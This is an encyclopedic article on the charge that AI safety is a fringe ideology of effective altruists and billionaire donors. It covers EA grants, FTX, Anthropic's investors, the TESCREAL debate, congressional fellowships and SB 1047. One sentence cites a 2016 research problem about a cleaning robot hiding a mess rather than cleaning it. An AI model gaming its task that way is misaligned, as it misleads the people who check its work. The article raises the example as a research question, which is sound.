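# The claim that AI safety is a fringe ideology of effective altruists and their billionaire funders

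## Effective altruism, its money and AI safety up to the FTX collapse (2022)

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. In political argument, the term usually covers only work on catastrophic risks, especially AI that people can no longer control. Around 2009, Oxford philosophers started effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Many critics of AI safety say that it is the ideology of this one movement and that a handful of billionaires fund it. They often point to Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whom a New York jury convicted of fraud in 2023.

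The charge comes from opposite ends of politics. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru made it from the left in November 2022, a few weeks after FTX collapsed. By September 2026 officials of the Trump administration were making it from the right. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Defense Department, told Fox News that calls for AI safety grew out of an entrenched and "pretty dystopian" ideology, as Scribner reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (2026). Anyone who makes the charge is usually making four claims at once:

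- EA money built the field of AI safety.
- People in the field share one ideology.
- Their worries are fringe, and few people outside the movement hold them.
- Governments and the public can therefore dismiss their warnings.

Grant records largely settle the claim about money. They are much weaker evidence of what researchers believe, or of how many other people believe it. The last claim is an inference that also assumes a warning loses credibility when the person giving it takes money from people who believe it.

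### From malaria nets to AI

*How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces EA to Giving What We Can, which the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded in 2009. Its members pledge at least 10% of their income to the charities that do the most good per dollar. Early favourite causes were malaria prevention and farm animal welfare.

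Some members then applied the same calculations to future people. Far more people may live after the present generation than are alive now, and if their lives count equally, the loss from human extinction would include all of those lives too. This argument is central to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics. It gives donors a reason to focus on existential risks, which are risks of extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Suppose, for example, that ten billion people are still to be born. A project that cuts the chance of extinction by one in a million would then save 10,000 lives on average. Saving that many people with malaria nets, at around $5,000 per life, would cost $50 million.

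The weak point is the one-in-a-million figure, because nobody can measure whether a research grant lowers the risk by that much, lowers it by a thousandth as much, or raises it. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of the largest donors to AI safety, conceded this in a discussion under *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview*, where he called unforeseen side effects a potential spoiler for "pretty much all longtermist interventions".

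AI rose to the top of the list because longtermists thought it could plausibly kill everyone, which they doubted climate change would do, and because they thought it might solve many of the world's other problems. *Why Sam Bankman-Fried’s FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research* (Kahn, 2022) describes how this mixture of hope and fear led EA students both into AI safety and into the laboratories building AI. But the worry does not depend on longtermism, since someone who expects dangerous AI within a few decades can fear it for the sake of people already alive.

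The worry about AI also predates EA. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in 1960 that people who give a task to a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want. In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, argued that a machine cleverer than any human could design still cleverer ones, and would be the last invention humanity need make, provided people could keep it under control. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook, took up the problem in the 2010s. In 2016 "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Dario Amodei, then at Google, and five co-authors including Paul Christiano, turned the worry into engineering questions, such as how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase in its way or hiding a mess it should clean up, and how to supervise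 it when checking every action is impractical. None of these questions depends on a premise about future generations. By 2017, however, EA's largest foundation was funding Russell's research centre, and Amodei and Christiano were advising the foundation.

### Gifts to nonprofits

That foundation was Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025, which distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It grew out of GiveWell, which rates charities. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* was a first, "shallow" look at the subject, with a warning that it fell short of GiveWell's usual standard of research. By 6 May 2016 the foundation's director had decided to make AI risk a major priority for that year, as Karnofsky (2016) announced in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.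 He chose it by EA's usual tests for a cause, rating it extremely important, highly neglected and reasonably tractable in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

The first sums were modest. Open Philanthropy gave $5.5 million to launch Russell's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, and the Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) put Open Philanthropy's total for AI risk at about $7.5 million by that autumn. Open Philanthropy also gave $500,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit older than EA. It had "strong reservations" about MIRI's research, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017*, but gave MIRI another $3.75 million over three years the next year, so it did not fund only people whose ideas it already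 accepted.

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy made a much larger grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy (2017) stated that, in return, Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance. The foundation expected the main benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money itself. It wrote that much of its other AI work aimed to "help build a general field and culture", which directly supports the claim about money. It also disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, by then both at OpenAI, lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

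It is debatable whether the $30 million was safety funding, since the foundation itself described most of OpenAI's work as advancing AI. One year's instalment, $10 million, was more than the Centre for Effective Altruism's estimate of all spending on AI safety in 2017, about $9 million. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey of grants last updated in January 2025, cites that estimate and a figure of about $40 million for EA donors' spending on AI safety in 2019. Both numbers come from EA organisations, and the survey concentrates on EA funds and leading AI companies. It counts only research on risks from advanced AI, excluding work on fairness, privacy and disinformation. These boundaries are part of the reason AI safety looks like an EA field in the survey.

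Other donors match this description less closely. Elon Musk gave $10 million in 2015 to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum network, gave the same institute cryptocurrency worth $665 million on paper, about twice the survey's total for all of Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants up to 2024.

Jaan Tallinn began giving when the field of AI safety was tiny. He wrote in 2025 that when he first took an interest, almost everyone who knew anything about it lived in the San Francisco Bay Area, with a few more in Oxford. For 2021 he reported $22 million in grants across his causes, more than the $14.4 million he had pledged under a formula tied to the price of the cryptocurrency ether. Some of his money also went to problems that critics of EA care about. Fortune (2020) reported that he had donated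 to the safety work of Faculty, a company studying bias and opacity in existing systems. He reasoned that the tools for understanding a medical AI might one day help people understand the intentions of a machine smarter than they are.

### Investments in Anthropic

Much of the confusion over EA's money comes from adding grants and investments together. Unlike a donor, an investor gets shares in return and may grow rich if the company does. The largest sums by far went into one company.

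In 2021 the Amodei siblings and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, which calls itself an AI safety and research company. It raised $124 million that May. Anthropic (2021) named Tallinn as the lead investor. Moskovitz also invested, as did Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who was not an effective altruist. SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022) dates the next round, of $580 million, to 29 April 2022. Bankman-Fried led it, and Anthropic again listed Tallinn among the investors, along with Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, two of Bankman-Fried's lieutenants. FTX's bankruptcy later showed that $500 million of this had come from Bankman-Fried's companies.

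Anthropic's stated purpose was to build large AI systems as well as make them safe. It denies being an EA company, but investors with EA ties led its first two funding rounds.

### Bankman-Fried and the Future Fund

Bankman-Fried told journalists that he had gone into finance because of "earning to give", the EA doctrine that a person may do more good by taking a highly paid job and donating the income than by working for a charity. In February 2022 he and his associates launched the FTX Future Fund. According to Kahn's *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (2022), the fund planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year and perhaps as much as $1 billion.

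A minority of this money went to AI. The fund reported that it had made 262 grants and investments by mid-June, worth about $132 million. AI accounted for 76 of them and about $20 million, or 15% of the money. Projects to build up EA itself received $34 million, and work on pandemics and recovery from catastrophe received $30 million. The fund's total reached $160 million by 1 September, and *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that about $32 million went to AI safety up to August. The recipients included Ought, a nonprofit that received $5 million to build an AI research assistant, and a mathematician at Cornell, who received $1.5 million for theoretical work.

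After the collapse, *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* repeated a much larger figure, a New York Times tally of more than $530 million that FTX had given or promised to over 70 AI organisations. That tally combines grants and investments. Without the $500 million invested in Anthropic, a little over $30 million is left, which is close to the estimate from the fund's grants.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The Future Fund's leaders and advisers resigned together, citing "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses behind it, and said they expected many grants to go unpaid. Some grantees who had already received money risked having to return it, because American bankruptcy law lets an estate reclaim certain payments made in the months before a filing. *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (Bloomberg Law, 2023) reported that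 in October 2023 FTX's new managers asked a court for permission to subpoena the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research nonprofit, about at least $6.5 million it had received. Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to return about $26.8 million, everything FTX had given it in 2022. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried in November 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024.

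EA's leaders condemned Bankman-Fried at once but disagreed on how much blame the movement shared. MacAskill, who had advised the Future Fund, wrote of his rage at Bankman-Fried and his "self-hatred for falling for this deception". He said that anyone who had committed fraud had abandoned EA's principles, and he cited older passages in which he and Ord had warned against doing harm for a good end. Kahn noted that those passages rested partly on a utilitarian calculation that the scandal would damage the cause more than the wrongdoing helped it. Moskovitz was harder on the movement, writing that EA had either encouraged Bankman-Fried's conduct or supplied a convenient excuse for it, and that both were bad.

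The FTX fraud is fair evidence about how well EA judged its donors and how much a young field had come to depend on one man's promises, but not about whether advanced AI is dangerous.

### Gebru's essay in Wired

On 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, Gebru combined these facts into an argument in the Wired article *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022). She had left Google two years earlier in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, and had since founded her own research institute. She was the best-known figure in AI ethics, the field that studies the harms of existing systems, such as wrongful arrests after false face recognition matches. That same month, Kahn had described the split between AI ethics and AI safety as entrenched and bitter.

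Gebru argues that research priorities follow funding. In her account, wealthy effective altruists believe that the most pressing problem is to stop a superhuman AI from destroying humanity, and that someone will build such an AI sooner or later. So they fund companies that try to build a benign one first, as well as institutes, university courses and prizes that draw students to the same project. She cites a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, that offered $100,000 in awards sponsored by the Future Fund. She thinks the result is a race to release ever larger models in the name of safety, while the people existing systems already harm get little attention.

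Her main financial example was Anthropic, which she wrote had raised $704 million in the previous year, mostly from EA billionaires such as Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried. The total is correct, as the sum of the $124 million and the $580 million, but more than four-fifths of it arrived in April 2022, not in the previous year. She was right that most of the money came from EA billionaires, since Bankman-Fried's $500 million alone makes up 71% of the total.

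It is harder to show that the money changed what researchers worked on. Amodei was writing about AI accidents in 2016, before Open Philanthropy's large grants, and Tallinn paid for research because he was already worried. In such cases the concern came before the funding, although funders can still decide which concerns get a laboratory to work on them. Kahn also pointed out that some of AI's richest backers, including Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI, shared many of EA's beliefs about AI without necessarily belonging to the movement.

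Of Gebru's charges against effective altruists, the sums best support her claim that they were speeding up AI. In 2022 Bankman-Fried put about fifteen times as much into a company building large models as his Future Fund granted to AI safety. Trump administration officials made the opposite accusation in 2026, that effective altruists were holding AI back.

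## The TESCREAL argument and the replies to it (2023 and 2024)

Gebru's Wired essay was about one movement and its money. In a longer paper, she and the philosopher Émile P. Torres set out to explain why so many AI companies were trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Torres knew some of the people involved. In *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, Torres told Sirius that they had come across transhumanism in the mid-2000s and at first criticised it. Torres then spent years in the longtermist movement before turning against it.

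The acronym TESCREAL began as a way to shorten the draft of Gebru and Torres's paper. Whenever they mentioned an influential person, they had to explain which of several overlapping movements that person belonged to, until it was "kind of impossible to get to the point", as Gebru recalled in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a joint talk from 2023. So Torres combined the initials of seven movements into one word. Gebru used it often on social media, and in June 2023 Torres explained it to a wider public in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. The Financial Times and Scientific American both used it within the year. The journal First Monday published the paper on 14 April 2024 in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue edited by Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf. The word has since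 spread well beyond people who share Gebru and Torres's politics. In *Meet TESCREAL, Silicon Valley’s New Faith*, Sammons (2026) used it to warn the readers of a conservative Catholic magazine about a rival religion.

The TESCREAL argument is the most developed case for the claim that people in AI safety share one ideology, but it doesn't support the claim that their worries are fringe. Gebru said in the talk that people who feared a superhuman AI had been fringe ten years earlier, when many researchers laughed at Elon Musk for comparing AI to the devil. She complains that they have since become too powerful for anyone in her field to avoid.

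### Seven ideologies and one philosopher

Torres defined the seven parts in the talk, and Globaia gives similar definitions in a guide to the paper:

- Transhumanism: people should use technology to enhance their bodies and minds so radically that they become "posthuman".
- Extropianism: the first organised transhumanist movement, dating from 1988, which added a libertarian faith in free markets and limitless growth.
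- Singularitarianism: an AI will start to improve itself, each improvement will speed up the next, and it will soon far surpass people.
- Cosmism, in the modern form that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel set out in 2010: posthuman minds should spread through space and re-engineer the universe.
- Rationalism: people can train themselves to reason better, the project of a community around the website LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009.
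- Effective altruism: in Torres's account, what rationalists arrive at when they turn from improving their reasoning to improving their morality.
- Longtermism: the value of what people do now depends almost entirely on its effects in the far future. A milder version counts those effects only as one of the most important considerations.

Torres used Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, as an example of why the paper needed an acronym. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, took part in the extropian movement in the 1990s, expects a singularity and helped to found longtermism. Those four links rest on what he believes or joined, while the other three are looser. Torres connected him to cosmism because he is a close colleague of Goertzel, and to rationalism and EA through his influence on both communities and through the office his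 institute shared for years with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

Bostrom's writings are better evidence than his office. According to Torres, his first paper on existential risk, from 2002, defined the idea in transhumanist terms. The paper listed "dysgenic pressures", the old eugicist fear that less intelligent people have more children, as a risk alongside nuclear war. Bostrom's own writing therefore shows a connection to eugenics, but it is much less clear whether he represents everyone else in the bundle. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, complained in 2024, "I've never in my life met a cosmist; apparently I'm great friends with them."

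### The descent from eugenics

According to Jaiswal's summary, *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), Gebru and Torres drew on writings by leading figures, investigative reporting on projects and their funding, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. They use this material to argue that the seven ideologies descend from eugenics, share many members, promise utopia and threaten apocalypse, carry discriminatory attitudes, and have very rich backers.

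The historical part divides eugenics into two waves. The first began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century. Its supporters wanted to change a population over generations by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. The second came with genetic engineering, which seemed to offer improvement within a single generation. The biologist Julian Huxley connects the two. He popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Many philosophers call the modern version "liberal eugenics" because individuals would choose their own enhancements. Torres doubts that it would stay liberal in practice.

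Gebru and Torres cite messages from 1996 on an extropian mailing list, in which leading figures ranked races by intelligence, as evidence that the old prejudices survived. They also cite approving references to Charles Murray, an American political scientist notorious for his writing on race and IQ. Their most telling evidence is a more recent account by Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, of a scoring system that the Centre for Effective Altruism had tested on people. She described a system that deducted points for an IQ of 100 and gave none for an IQ below 120. People working on AI scored highest, and people working on poverty or climate change scored low.

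The ancestry of an idea does not settle whether it is true, so none of this can show that a belief about AI is false. An older version of *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a project page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, links to an article on how eugenics shaped statistics. Galton developed correlation and regression largely to study heredity, and researchers now use both to measure racial bias in software. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the same method to the critics and traces their talk of millenarian faith to Christian theology of the early and middle twentieth century, an origin that does not refute their argument either.

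Investigators can still use a movement's intellectual ancestry to decide where to look. A movement whose forerunners ranked people by intelligence deserves some suspicion when one of its organisations does the same, and Cremer's account gives some grounds for that suspicion. The account is evidence about how effective altruists valued people, but it has no bearing on whether a self-improving AI would stay under control.

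The argument is also weak in tracing the line of descent through transhumanism. Gebru allowed in the talk that the ideologies behind the last four letters, R, E, A and L, do not have to be transhumanist, although she thought longtermists seemed very much like transhumanists. She saw a utilitarian urge to maximise something in all seven ideologies. Torres added that nobody has to be a utilitarian to be a transhumanist, an effective altruist or a longtermist, however influential utilitarianism has been among them. That leaves overlapping similarities among the seven, and a donor who came to EA to buy malaria nets may share very few of them.

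Seth Lazar, a philosopher who works on AI, called the account "highly polemical" and said that it ignored many other strands in the history of the field. Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning belongs to one of those strands. Torres replied that being polemical is in the eye of the beholder, which addresses the complaint about tone but not the one about omissions.

### Shared premises or one creed

In June 2024, Ozy Brennan attacked the idea of a bundle in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in Asterisk, a magazine with EA ties. Brennan first concedes, however, that a name for unspoken premises that even opponents share is useful to outsiders. Yudkowsky believes that nobody knows how to build an AGI that would not wipe out humanity, and wants research halted indefinitely. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen believes that AI will be the most beneficial invention in history and that people who delay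 it have blood on their hands. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will do much to determine the future, and that the future will get very strange very quickly. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared faith in elections and free speech would be obvious to a medieval peasant.

Brennan objects that Torres assumes everyone taking part in a conversation believes its premises. Many effective altruists worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism or wanting to settle space, and many people who work on AI have never heard of any of the seven ideologies.

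Gebru and Torres had partly anticipated this. They grant that people working on AGI may not see how close they are to these views, and claim only that the ideologies "drive the AGI race even though not everyone associated" with it subscribes to them. This claim is more careful but harder to prove, because it is about causes. The early history favours it. Gebru points out that Musk and Peter Thiel funded DeepMind, whose founders openly meant to build AGI, that alarm over Google's purchase of DeepMind led to OpenAI, and that dissatisfied OpenAI staff founded Anthropic.

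Ideology explains the money that followed less well. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* points to a "straightforwardly commercial logic" in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, which counts AGI as achieved once AI can create $100 billion in profits. A company with that target has little need for an ideology to keep it competing to build AGI.

James Hughes and Eli Sennesh had criticized the TESCREAL argument more harshly than Brennan a year earlier, in June 2023. They called it a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumped together philosophies with mutually exclusive tenets. Hughes directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which is sympathetic to left-wing transhumanism, so the acronym grouped his own politics with Thiel's. The two returned to the subject in Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times* (2025), a podcast episode that also discussed what an alternative to "bourgeois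 futurism" might be.

They are right that the parts of TESCREAL conflict. Extropians wanted free markets, not governments, to steer the future. Yudkowsky was an active extropian in the 1990s, but he now supports an international treaty that would permit military strikes on countries developing dangerous AI. His career is good evidence that the movements shared members, but not that they shared a stable set of beliefs.

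Gebru and Torres rely on published writings and known donations and allege no secret plan, so "conspiracy theory" is too strong a term for their paper. The term fits parts of the talk better. Gebru said there that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, had never belonged to the bundle, but then spoke to Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and was "all of a sudden" in "full-blown Doomer mode". She linked the alarm of Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, to his former student Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. She thought little of Hinton's arguments, but she did not consider whether rapid progress in AI might have changed either researcher's mind. If meeting a believer is enough to explain why someone changed their mind, no outsider's agreement can count as independent.

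### Utopia, apocalypse and the odds

Gebru and Torres say the seven ideologies also share an expectation that AGI will bring either paradise or extinction. Torres said in the talk that doomers, who think AI may well kill everyone, and accelerationists, who want it as fast as possible, hope for much the same future of digital minds, immortality and space colonies. In Torres's view, they differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone first. On DAIR's current project page, Torres says the visions of effective altruists and "effective accelerationists" are "more or less identical". Torres still held this view in 2026, after a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's home. RNS's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) reported that Torres regarded the split between the camps as a family quarrel.

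Gebru and Torres are therefore criticizing the race to build AGI. They do not claim that anyone invented the fear of AI as a pretext for regulation, and they want more regulation themselves. In the talk, Gebru called for rules requiring companies to disclose their training data, get people's consent before using their work, and stop exploiting the workers who label and filter the data. People who use the acronym to defend faster AI have to ignore half of the people it covers.

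The list of wealthy backers shows this. It includes Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, who all gave money to AI safety, but also Thiel and Andreessen. Jaiswal reports that, by Gebru and Torres's count, the people on the list have put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle. Open Philanthropy granted roughly a third of a billion dollars for AI safety up to 2024, so most of that total must have gone to other things, presumably including investments in AI companies.

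Musk fits the pattern of utopia and apocalypse best. Gebru says he warns of catastrophe whenever someone else controls the leading AI company, then starts his own. Her latest example was the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, which Musk signed. She said he announced his company xAI the next day. He announced it in July, but he had incorporated it about two weeks before the letter came out, which supports her point more strongly.

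Torres left longtermism partly because of what they had read about utopian movements that turned violent. They reasoned that if the end is paradise and the end justifies the means, it is hard to say what would be ruled out. Bostrom's estimate that 10<sup>58</sup> people, most of them digital, could one day live in the accessible universe shows why this is worrying. A project that lowered the risk of extinction by one part in 10<sup>40</sup>, far too little for anyone to detect, would still save 10<sup>18</sup> lives on average, more than a hundred million times the number of people now alive. Compared with such numbers, any present suffering looks trivial. Bostrom wrote that a "giant massacre for man" could be a "small misstep for mankind".

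Brennan answers that philosophers in these circles treat such results as paradoxes and try to escape them, and that Torres has found little evidence of anyone acting on them. Effective altruists call refusing to follow an argument to a monstrous conclusion "getting off the crazy train", although Brennan admits that they struggle to give a principle for when to do so. Bankman-Fried is a difficult case for this defence. Brennan treats him as the sort of wrongdoer any large movement will contain, but Moskovitz put part of the blame on effective altruism itself.

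Brennan also thinks the dispute over priorities is really about facts. People who expect AI to threaten extinction within 30 years will worry about AI, people who don't will worry about climate change, and "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". How far that is true depends on how likely extinction is. A 10% chance of AI killing everyone means 800 million expected deaths among the eight billion people alive today, so the case for worrying about it doesn't need to count future generations, as it would if the chance were one in a trillion. Gebru recalled hearing an argument based on tiny odds more than ten years before the talk, from someone back from an EA conference who said that even a minute chance of extinction outweighed everything else. Brennan says hardly anyone now reasons this way, because most people who fear advanced AI expect it well before 2100. Both may be right about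 the people they have in mind.

Later in the same essay, however, Brennan writes that the disagreement is "entirely and exclusively" about what utopia ought to look like. That is a dispute about values, and forecasts of when AGI will arrive cannot settle whether people should want posthuman successors.

Torres answers the charge that critics of longtermism neglect future people by separating longtermism from long-term thinking. A person can care about the climate or the storage of nuclear waste for the sake of later generations, they say, without accepting a duty to colonise space and create as many people as possible. Brennan finds Torres's alternative worse, quoting a call to slow or "completely halt further technological innovation" and pointing out that half of all children died before the age of 15 for most of human history, compared with 4% today. That is a fair criticism of Torres's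 programme, but it does not undermine the distinction. In a 2025 paper, AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making, treated long-term risks from AI as serious but rejected the focus on AGI, a position that depends on the same distinction.

### Systems that nobody can fully test

The last part of the paper concerns engineering. AGI has no agreed definition. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* quotes OpenAI's charter, which describes systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", a description based more on economic value than on technical properties. Gebru and Torres call such systems "unscoped". They write in their paper's abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reposted, that "undefined systems like 'AGI' cannot be appropriately tested for safety".

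A program that looks for tumours in mammograms is an example of what Gebru and Torres mean by a well-scoped system. Its purpose determines which images to test it on, which patients to include and which mistakes matter, so a hospital can compare its error rate with a radiologist's and decide whether to use it. A chatbot offered for any purpose has no defined set of tests. Testers can check whether it helps people build weapons or gives bad medical advice, but a good result applies only to what they thought to test. Gebru and Torres think the size of these models makes the problem worse, because companies are less likely to document or even understand the enormous datasets the models require.

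This argument doesn't depend on the history of Huxley and Galton or on what the founders of AI companies believe. It applies to chatbots already on sale, whether or not anyone calls them AGI. However, a system that is testable because its purpose is narrow can still cause harm. Face recognition, for example, has a well-defined task, yet false arrests after mistaken matches are among the harms Gebru cites most often.

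Gebru and Torres add that companies use the language of safety to escape responsibility. A company that presents itself as humanity's protector against a future AI can distract attention from what it is doing now. Gebru's examples in the talk were mostly about OpenAI. While it talked of saving the world, workers in Kenya were filtering disturbing output for ChatGPT, and one of them said he had lost his family because of five months of this work. OpenAI also asked the US Congress for regulation, then suggested that it might leave the European Union when the EU regulated. Journalists and regulators can check these charges about conduct company by company. Some may be justified even if the companies believe their warnings, but the charges do not show that the warnings are wrong.

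The testing argument gives people a reason to take the warnings seriously, because building an AGI is a gamble if nobody can establish that it would be safe. Yudkowsky wants a halt for much the same reason. Brennan notes that Torres, too, supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Gebru has stayed focused on the present. In a November 2026 interview, Duran's *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, she was still warning about the environmental damage from AI data centres, which she considers largely unnecessary.

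## Who pays for AI safety, and how its funding became a political argument (2023 to 2026)

In October 2023, the argument over EA's money reached Congress when Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, a report on policy staff whose salaries Open Philanthropy paid through a nonprofit. Most of the critics it quoted shared Gebru's worry that talk of extinction would crowd out rules on existing harms. Within two years, the Trump administration's AI adviser was pointing to the same donors to argue against most regulation of AI.

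### Open Philanthropy in Washington

Open Philanthropy effectively created the nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for its first fellows. American law lets nonprofits pay people to work temporarily in Congress and federal agencies, and other groups do this too. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, had put three senators in charge of AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Blumenthal wanted companies to need a licence to work on advanced AI.

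Think tanks received much more. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) got $55 million before it opened in 2019 and $42 million in 2021, almost all of its funding. The RAND Corporation got $15.5 million in April and May 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity, which its chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend as he saw fit. That September, Matheny became a trustee of the body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. In April 2023, a RAND researcher, Jeff Alstott, emailed a plan for AI licensing to members of another donor's network. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff, and asked the recipients to keep it and his name off the public internet. RAND said he made this request because the plan was unfinished.

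Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called the fellowships a conflict of interest. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, an Open Philanthropy officer sat on its board, and Karnofsky was married to its president. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that licensing would entrench the few companies that could get a licence. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought Congress had the patience to pass only one AI law, which might address the wrong risks.

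Open Philanthropy replied that it had no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows, that its officer held no financial interest in Anthropic, and that rules for the largest models would burden rich companies but not small ones. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. His answer is only partly convincing, because in an August 2022 document Open Philanthropy had described suitable applicants as people who shared its concern with global catastrophic risks, although it also said that they did not need to hold any particular worldview.

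Politico showed that one foundation had paid for a great deal of access, some of it poorly disclosed. It had much less evidence that the fellows changed any law. One Senate fellow worked mostly on biotechnology, and another, on the Commerce Committee, worked mostly on a semiconductor law. Contrary to the critics' theory, the network also did not always push for what suited Anthropic, since Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, had publicly opposed licensing that June.

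A researcher quoted in POLITICO's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* gave a likelier explanation of the influence, saying that policy staff heard about existential risk so constantly that it stayed on their minds. This kind of influence doesn't require anyone to lie or profit, and disclosure rules would do little to reduce it.

### California's SB 1047

The same argument came up in California over SB 1047, a bill that Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced in February 2024. It covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and be able to shut a model down. The state could have sued them over catastrophes such as an attack with mass casualties or $500 million in damage.

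Opponents, including people at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, presented the bill as an EA project. One of its three sponsors (in California, groups that help draft and promote a bill) was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. According to Techdirt's *2023*, a review of that year's "AI panic", Open Philanthropy had provided over 90% of the center's funding. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had also co-founded a company that tested AI systems for safety and might have gained customers from the law. He gave up his shares after critics pointed this out.

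The other two sponsors fit the description poorly. Economic Security Project Action was best known for promoting a guaranteed income. Encode Justice, a youth group, began in 2020 by opposing a California plan to replace cash bail with risk-scoring algorithms, a classic concern of AI ethics. Anthropic asked for changes, then judged that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it.

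The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them for something risky, and so might give the public a false sense of security. Supporters could answer that objection or amend the bill to meet it, but they could do neither with the complaint about who had funded the Center for AI Safety.

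### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

By 2025 critics were accusing AI safety's funders of manufacturing public opinion as well as buying access to Congress. That November David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" with $1 billion behind it. As Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms. He attributed the American result to "propaganda money".

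Open Philanthropy answered that AI could greatly speed up science and economic growth but also posed unprecedented risks, and called this "a view shared by leaders across the political spectrum". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by April 2026 Sacks had left the post and founded his own political fund for AI.

A gap between two countries doesn't show what caused it. If donors had manufactured the distrust, Americans would mostly have the fears those donors paid to spread. But Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, told Roytburg that people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs. This is a serious problem for Sacks, because the billion-dollar total he cited doesn't count spending on most of those worries. The total came from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, and she specified in 2023 that it left out spending on the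 labour market, fairness, privacy and disinformation.

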